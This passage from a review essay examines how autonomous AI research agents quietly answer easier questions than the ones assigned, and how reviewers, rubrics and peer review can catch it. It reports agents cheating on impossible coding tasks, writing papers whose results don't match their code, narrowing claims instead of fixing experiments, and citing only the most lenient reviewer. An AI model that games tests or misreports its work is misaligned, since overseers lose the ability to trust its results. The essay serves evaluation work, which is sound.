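The other was the question about hallucinations in models that interpret images. The agents' main result was a method for reducing hallucinations in which the model misreads the image. They halved the output of one component in each of the last two layers while the model read the prompt, which raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, Du and Chung measured a gain of only 0.8 percentage points for the same model, and gains of 1.2 to 12.7 points for three others. The agents also proposed that the method works because it stops habits of language from overriding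 what the model sees. The accuracy gain supports the method much more directly than this explanation.

### Keeping a record of the problem

The record an agent keeps can also affect what it does next. Most research agents store their code, its scores and a history of changes. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also keeps a Problem State, a list of the problems that seem to be limiting its results. Each entry contains the evidence for the problem and several possible solutions, each with a confidence score *b* between 0 and 1.

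The agent builds the list by examining the data and reading the literature, then tests one change at a time. It chooses the solution with the highest value of

priority = *b* / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the number of times it has already worked on that problem. If the result improves by at least the amount predicted, the agent keeps the change and raises its confidence. Otherwise it restores the old version and lowers it. A supervising agent with a stronger model also checks the work every 10 steps.

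Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the record more cleanly than Du and Chung tested their mechanisms. They measured how often the agent reached a medal-level score on 22 MLE-Bench competitions, with the same models and a 24-hour limit.

| What the agent keeps | Contests with a medal-level score |
|---|---|
| Code and scores only | 56.1% |
| A list of problems without evidence | 77.3% |
| A list with evidence, never updated | 83.3% |
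| The full Problem State | 89.4% |

Writing down the problems made the largest difference, and updating the list added about six points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the supervising agent.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with a score, where a problem is whatever keeps the score low. An agent that has to explain how a network represents time has no score to show which gap in its explanation matters most. The priority formula could also lead it away from the question. Suppose the agent has made three attempts at a central problem, and its best remaining idea for that problem has a confidence of 0.8. The idea's priority is 0.8/(3 + 1) = 0.2. An idea with a confidence of 0.3 for a minor problem the agent has never tried has a priority of 0.3, so the agent works on the minor problem first. This makes sense when any way of raising the score will do, but not when the agent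 was asked to solve the central problem.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes a record for research questions. The record stores the original question next to the agent's hypotheses and the evidence for and against them, and raises an alarm when the agent's next action is no longer similar enough to the question. In the paper's example, an agent asked to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models gradually moves to testing prompts. Such an alarm might catch this shift, but it could miss a substitute that uses the same words as the question, such as the Personas agent's word list for verbosity.

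### What the goal can specify

Changing the written goal takes almost no effort, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) reports on an agent that worked unattended for tens of hours. Its instructions included firm prohibitions and required it to state what result would prove a hypothesis wrong. The researchers believe this wording "proved decisive", because an agent uses any freedom its instructions leave it. They also report that a colleague with similar instructions got a different design and a lower score, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

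Agents sometimes follow such instructions too literally. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), researchers told an agent to stop as soon as it beat the published result, and it did so even when the gain was marginal. In long runs, the opposite is common. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their two agents a paid credit for an outside review of its paper, and only one used it.

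The Station study gave Codex Multiagent-v2 detailed instructions, which required controls, held-out data, independent checks of the main conclusions, a minimum amount of experiment time and a report that included negative results. Codex still recovered only 15.4% of the findings. These requirements make an answer more reliable, but they don't specify which answer would be worth having. One of them may even have encouraged the agents to substitute an easier question, because they could deal with a serious objection if it was "reflected in narrower claims".

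Rules against cheating have similar limits. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with prompts carefully written to discourage it. GPT-5 still cheated in 54% of cases on one set of tasks. The result shows that an instruction alone may not be enough, although the model is now old and cheating on a test is different from changing a question.

Committing to an analysis in advance leaves less room for convenient choices. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) deals with studies that use a language model to analyse data, where a researcher can try different prompts until one gives the desired result. It proposes that researchers fix the whole procedure, then run it on a suitable model released later. This reduced the problem, but four of the six models released afterwards still allowed at least one manipulated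 result. Researchers also have to wait for a new model.

The goal can also allow the agent to report that it has no answer, an option that the TabPFN agent didn't have. Nobody has yet repeated that run with the option available, and an agent that gives up after 14 hours might simply use it to stop earlier. The option therefore needs conditions. For the TabPFN question, the goal could ask for three things:

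- a detector tested on data that changed in real life;
- the same method applied to XGBoost, to show whether it depends on this kind of model;
- if no detector works, a list of the signals tried and the smallest effect that each test could have found.

Similarly, Chen, Peng and colleagues have their agent mark each problem as resolved, limited by resources or unresolved. In a contest on detecting breast cancer, a larger network did much worse than a small one, and the agent ran out of time while trying to fix the training. It marked the problem as limited by resources, so readers of its notes would know that the idea might still work.

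### Persisting in the wrong direction

Any rule that keeps an agent on a difficult question can also keep it on a hopeless one. The Supervisor forbids agents to leave a question when their results are poor. An earlier version of Station, described in *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025), had the opposite rule. Agents worked on scored tasks, and if the best score hadn't improved for a set time, such as 100 ticks, all agents had to abandon the leading method and start again from something simpler. Chung and Du had found that agents often became fixated on a complicated method that broke easily.

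Both rules can be right, because only some tasks have a score that shows when work has stalled. Without one, a series of failures may mean that the direction is wrong or that the agent hasn't yet done the experiment that would make it work. Success can mislead an agent too. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent read a list of directions in its instructions but never tried several on its own, and kept returning to the kinds of change that had recently worked. A commitment rule would have made this worse. The paper attributes the agent's narrow search mainly to the workflow, which kept whatever improved the score, and suggests requiring some ambitious hypotheses and regular checks on how varied the agent's attempts are.

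Another agent or a person can also redirect the agent that runs the experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of work with two systems in which a lack of progress triggers new instructions. In one, a critic agent told the researcher agent to represent the relations between neighbouring items explicitly, which produced the largest improvement of any single instruction. In the other, more than 150 rounds showed that changing the model could not remove a trade-off, and a person then solved the problem with a separate processing step. The long search was useful, but the agent would not have found that solution by continuing it.

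Station can use a strict commitment because several agents work at once. If each agent independently has a 30% chance of choosing a worthwhile direction, an agent working alone has a 70% chance of being held to a poor one. With six agents, one of them acting as Supervisor, the chance that at least one of the other five chooses well is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. The advantage is smaller in practice, because agents with similar models will often make the same mistake.

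The commitment also uses much of the budget. Sixty ticks are a fifth of a Station run, and a fifth of the six days that Kirgis and colleagues allowed would be about 29 hours. For an agent working alone, a rule based on evidence might be safer than one based on time. The agent could leave a direction at any point after running a test with enough statistical power. This rule would have prevented the TabPFN agent from discarding six ideas after weak experiments, without forcing it to spend a day on an idea that a good test had already ruled out.

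## Judging whether the question was answered

Every sentence in a report can be accurate even though the agent answered an easier question than the one assigned, so checking the claims one by one won't reveal the problem. The reader has to compare the results with the original assignment, and it is best to start with the assignment before opening the report.

### A procedure for reading a report

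1. Write down the original question and what would count as an answer. Do this first, because a good introduction can make a changed question sound like the assigned one.
2. Read the methods and results without the title, abstract or conclusion, and write down the question that those results answer. Name the system the agent studied, what it changed, what it measured and what it compared the result with.
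3. Put the two questions side by side and mark every difference. For each one, check whether the report admits the difference and explains how the narrower result bears on the original question.
4. Check the measures and data against the concept. Could the number rise while the concept stayed the same? Could the concept change while the number stayed the same?
5. List the hypotheses that the agent dropped, with the size of each test and the smallest effect it could reliably have detected. A null result from a test with low power is little reason to drop anything.
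6. Find the moment in the logs when the goal changed. Note what had just happened and how much time and money the agent had left.

The last step can take far longer than the others. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports over a hundred hours spent on the agents' logs from its shadow evaluations. A supervisor with less time can compare the agent's first plan with the abstract of each later draft, then read only the part of the log where the wording changes.

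It isn't safe to rely on an agent's report of its experiments without checking the files. Zhang and colleagues found that 77% of Kimi Code's papers contained results or settings that didn't match the code and outputs, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex.

### Applying it to the Personas paper

The Personas question was whether researchers can decompose, measure and control personas in a "trait space" by changing a model's weights. On a natural reading, an answer would start from how models behave, find a few traits that explain that behavior, and show that a model's position in the space predicts what it will do.

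The review that David Africa wrote for Kirgis and colleagues describes what the agent did. It trained models towards five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and compared the resulting changes in the weights. If *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are two such changes, their cosine similarity is

cos(*d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>) = (*d*<sub>1</sub> · *d*<sub>2</sub>) / (|*d*<sub>1</sub>| |*d*<sub>2</sub>|),

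which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Runs on the same trait gave more similar directions than runs on different traits. To measure how strongly a model expressed a trait, the agent mainly used the share of the model's words that appeared on a fixed list for that trait.

The question these results answer is therefore roughly whether training a model on text in one of five styles changes its weights in a repeatable direction, and whether the model then uses more words typical of that style.

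| What the assignment asked for | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Decompose personas into traits | Chose five traits in advance |
| Measure the traits | Counted words from a list for each trait |
| Control personas through the weights | Changed the style of a model's answers, with no advantage over activations when both methods had equal capacity |
| Test a behaviour it hadn't trained | Looked for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and failed to produce either |

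The first row contains the largest change. Decomposing something means starting with the whole and finding its parts, but the agent started with parts it had picked itself. Africa would have accepted a principled list, such as the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. The agent's choice of traits also affects the finding that they are largely independent, because an agent that picks five very different styles will probably find that they differ. When the agent expanded the list to ten traits, the results did not extend to them.

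The word lists fail both parts of the fourth step. Africa called the measure "potentially circular", because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted vocabulary typical of that trait. A model could learn the vocabulary without becoming more cautious in its decisions. A trait can also change without changing the score. For verbosity, a 50-word answer with 5 listed words scores 0.1, and so does a 500-word answer with 50 of them. The agent also had language models judge some of the runs, but only to corroborate the word counts.

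The comparison for the directions was weak too. The agent showed that they stood out against random, mutually orthogonal directions, but Africa also wanted a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions. Without it, a reader can't tell how much of the similarity between runs comes from the trait and how much from fine-tuning in general.

The most important hypothesis the agent dropped was that trained traits would carry over to other behaviours. Africa suspected that the training texts largely caused the negative result. There were few of them, the agent or the model had written them, and reward hacking and emergent misalignment are hard to produce even with good data. Repeating the test on larger models, as the agent did, doesn't fix poor training data. The same problem weakens the finding about emergent misalignment that Africa considered significant, since poor data could have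 produced it too.

The agent had no evidence against the two planned methods it never tried, and it stopped exploring so early that lack of time or money could not have been the reason.

The paper contains all three outputs the assignment required, so a supervisor who checked only for their presence would have passed it. Comparing the two questions shows that the paper studies five writing styles and leaves the question about personas open.

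### What the AI reviewers caught

Both agents could get criticism without waiting for the experts, from a subagent that acted as referee and from three outside tools (the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink). The referee never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it named many of the problems that the experts later raised. It described the Personas traits as hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case", and asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity rather than topic. On the TabPFN paper, it objected that the failure of six hand-designed signals doesn't establish that nothing inside the model can help, an objection Viet Nguyen also made in the expert review.

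The agents therefore had the right criticism but didn't act on it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to the reviews, which listed the serious objections among many small ones. The agents gave them all similar weight. They responded to fundamental criticism by narrowing claims and adding caveats, which addresses an objection in the text but leaves the experiment unchanged.

When the reviewers disagreed, both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford reviewer, the most lenient of the tools. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical.

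Because the referee never saw the assignment, it could judge the paper but couldn't tell whether the question had changed.

### Testing whether AI reviewers recognise quality

The referee's rejections match the experts' verdicts, but a program that rejected every paper would have had the same record. Showing that a reviewer recognises quality requires knowing both how often it accepts good papers and how often it accepts bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues had no good papers in their sample, so they could estimate only the rate for bad papers. The fifteen rounds were not independent tests of that rate, because they covered only two papers.

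Larger tests use papers that a conference has already accepted or rejected. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer this way. The evaluation included a reviewer that rejects every paper, which judged 56% of the 2025 papers correctly because the conference had rejected most of them. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects every paper then scores 50%, the same as guessing.

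The table combines their results with Zhang and colleagues' test of the Stanford reviewer. Both AI reviewers judged papers from ICLR 2025. The human figures compare two NeurIPS committees that read the same papers in 2021.

| Reviewer | Accepts accepted papers | Accepts rejected papers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer | 83% | 52% | 66% |
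| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 76% | 52% | 62% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that their reviewer performs comparably to humans, and the balanced accuracy supports this, but the two make opposite kinds of errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the AI reviewer accepted about half of those that the conference had rejected. Accepting weak papers is the more worrying error when screening agents' work, because agents can produce such papers easily.

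The value of an acceptance also depends on how many papers are good. ICLR accepted about 32% of submissions in 2025. If the Stanford reviewer accepts a paper from such a pool, the probability that the conference accepted it too is

(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.41.

The favourable review raises the probability only from 32% to 41%, so the agents had little reason to cite it.

Newer models do better than this in some tests. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had accepted a third as oral presentations and a third as posters, and rejected the rest. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished the orals, which the conference valued most, from the posters. Human ratings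 did, partly because the conference used them in making its decisions.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counted the comments that each paper received in pairs of stronger and weaker papers. OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a Chicago laboratory, made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs when it used GPT-5.5, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is the best result of the group, but the pairs came from opposite ends of the quality range. The papers were also from 2021 and 2022 conferences, so the model may have learned during training which ones became well known. When the stronger papers were those a conference had singled out and the weaker ones were rejects, the figure fell to 66%, with a confidence interval that included 50%.

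### Errors inside a paper

AI reviewers are more clearly good at finding specific mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the same system found 71.6% of the errors. It found 85% of those in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They tested twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and retrieves cited papers to check what they report. Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with a long set of instructions found 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The Stanford reviewer, which they ran only on the astrophysics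 papers, found 41%. Most systems had false alarm rates below 10% on copies without planted errors.

Some of these errors resemble the signs of a changed question. For instance, Zubeldia and colleagues planted contradictions between an abstract and the rest of the paper. A reader would see the same kind of contradiction if an agent kept its original claim but ran a smaller study. But if the agent also rewrites the abstract to match the smaller study, the paper is consistent, and a reader can detect the change only by comparing the paper with the assignment.

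Recognising that a paper answers a different question from the one assigned requires judging the whole paper, and AI reviewers contribute less here. When Nguyen and colleagues sorted comments on conference papers by subject, humans had written 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other matters concerning the whole paper. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview complained mostly about false alarms and minor points, which fits the experience of the two agents. None of these tests included a sound paper on the wrong question, the error that matters most here. Researchers could test for it by giving a reviewer a good paper with either its real assignment or a slightly broader one, and checking whether the reviewer notices when the two don't match.

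### Blind peer review

Developers who want human judgment can submit an agent's paper to a conference, where reviewers don't know who wrote it. The best-known case is the AI Scientist-v2 paper mentioned earlier, one of three that Sakana AI submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. The paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which would probably have been enough for acceptance, but the developers withdrew it as they had agreed beforehand.

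Lu and colleagues call this a milestone, and it shows that a machine-written paper can satisfy reviewers. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and if three papers each have an independent 70% chance, at least one will be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>). People had also chosen the most promising outputs at each stage, though they didn't edit the papers. The developers' own reviewers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

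In March 2026, *Nature* published the developers' account of the AI Scientist. Its publication supports their description of the system but does not count as a second acceptance of the AI's workshop paper.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard. Its paper on automatically tricking language models into complying with harmful requests was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript and took part in the internal review and the reply to reviewers. The acceptance is therefore good evidence about a human-assisted system, but weaker evidence about an agent working alone.

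The two-committee trials at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 show how much luck a single acceptance can involve. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, this means 12.5% of all papers are accepted only by the first committee, which is half of its acceptances. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on 37.5% of papers and reject three quarters of each other's choices, so real reviewers do better than chance, but not by enough for one decision to settle a paper's quality.

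AI may be writing a growing share of blind reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, that AI wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026. Such software can make mistakes, but if the estimate is roughly right, acceptance at a conference partly reflects AI judgments of the papers.

Blind review's main weakness for detecting substitution is that reviewers never see the assignment, so they would miss almost any change of question that still produced a coherent and interesting paper. AI Scientist-v2 had received only the workshop's theme, so there was no precise question to compare its paper with. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on things that hadn't worked. An agent that abandoned a hard question and wrote up its failures might do well at such a venue.

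Blind review can also reject a good answer. A supervisor may need to know whether a method works on one company's data, and a careful "no" would be useful to them even if a conference rejected it for lack of novelty.

### Grading by the original authors

The authors who grade a shadow evaluation know the assignment, so they can recognise substitutions that an ordinary reviewer would miss. For instance, Viet Nguyen could name real datasets that would have been a better test than artificial changes.

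These graders are most likely to miss a substitution that they made themselves. If they had also used convenient word lists to measure personality in their own paper, an agent that did the same would have seemed sensible to them. The assignment may already contain such a substitution. The Personas assignment called for changes to the weights, so neither the graders nor the agent had to ask whether weights are a good place to look for a persona.

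The opposite risk is that they reject a good answer because it isn't theirs. Africa's side comment that the agent missed the point of the original paper is a mild example. This preference probably didn't decide the two verdicts, but it would matter more for a stronger paper that used an unfamiliar approach.

Authors could reduce this risk by writing down, before the run, which results they would accept from any method. An expert who hasn't worked on the question could then also grade the paper. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar project in the natural sciences, by Ahmed and colleagues, in which the graders were experts who hadn't written the original studies. Those studies were already public, however, so the project lacked the main protection against an agent finding the answer online.

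### Rubrics applied by a model

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader scores separately. A language model can apply one to hundreds of papers, which experts can't. MLR-Bench, for example, has models use rubrics to grade research on 201 topics from machine-learning workshops. Zhang and colleagues had three agents score each paper on nine dimensions, including novelty, soundness, significance and whether the results matched the files. The graders could read the code and logs, and their average scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than the Stanford reviewer's on a ten-point scale.

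Access to the files makes invented results harder to hide, but an agent can still score well on a rubric by choosing an easier question. Codex scored best on the dimensions related to reliability, although many of its papers were small pilot studies. The AI reviewers also gave credit for honesty about negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength. A paper with a small claim can do well on soundness, reproducibility and honesty without addressing the assigned question.

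A rubric misses any substitution that satisfies the wording of its items. The Personas paper would have met a requirement for "at least one test" of an untrained behaviour, however uninformative the test was. Tighter wording helps catch the substitutions its author foresees, but it makes the rubric more likely to reject a good answer that nobody expected. An agent that showed personas don't form a trait space at all might have answered the question well and still failed an item that required evidence of independent traits. A list of expected findings, as in a rediscovery task, has the same weakness.

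How detailed the grader's instructions should be depends on its task. On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence prompt with 978 lines of instructions, and the share of planted errors that Claude Opus 4.7 found rose from 37% to 53%. GPT-5.5 barely improved, from 60.5% to 61.3%. Detailed instructions may make judgments of overall quality worse. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez cite work by Li and colleagues in which official conference guidelines brought AI reviews closer to human ones, while rigid scoring by rubric could move them further away.

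A rubric can at least include the comparison that blind reviewers cannot make. The grader would first read only the methods and results and write down the question they answer. It would then see the assignment and list how the two questions differ, with the passage in the report that justifies each difference. A person would still have to decide which differences matter, but would start from a short list instead of a paper written to persuade them.
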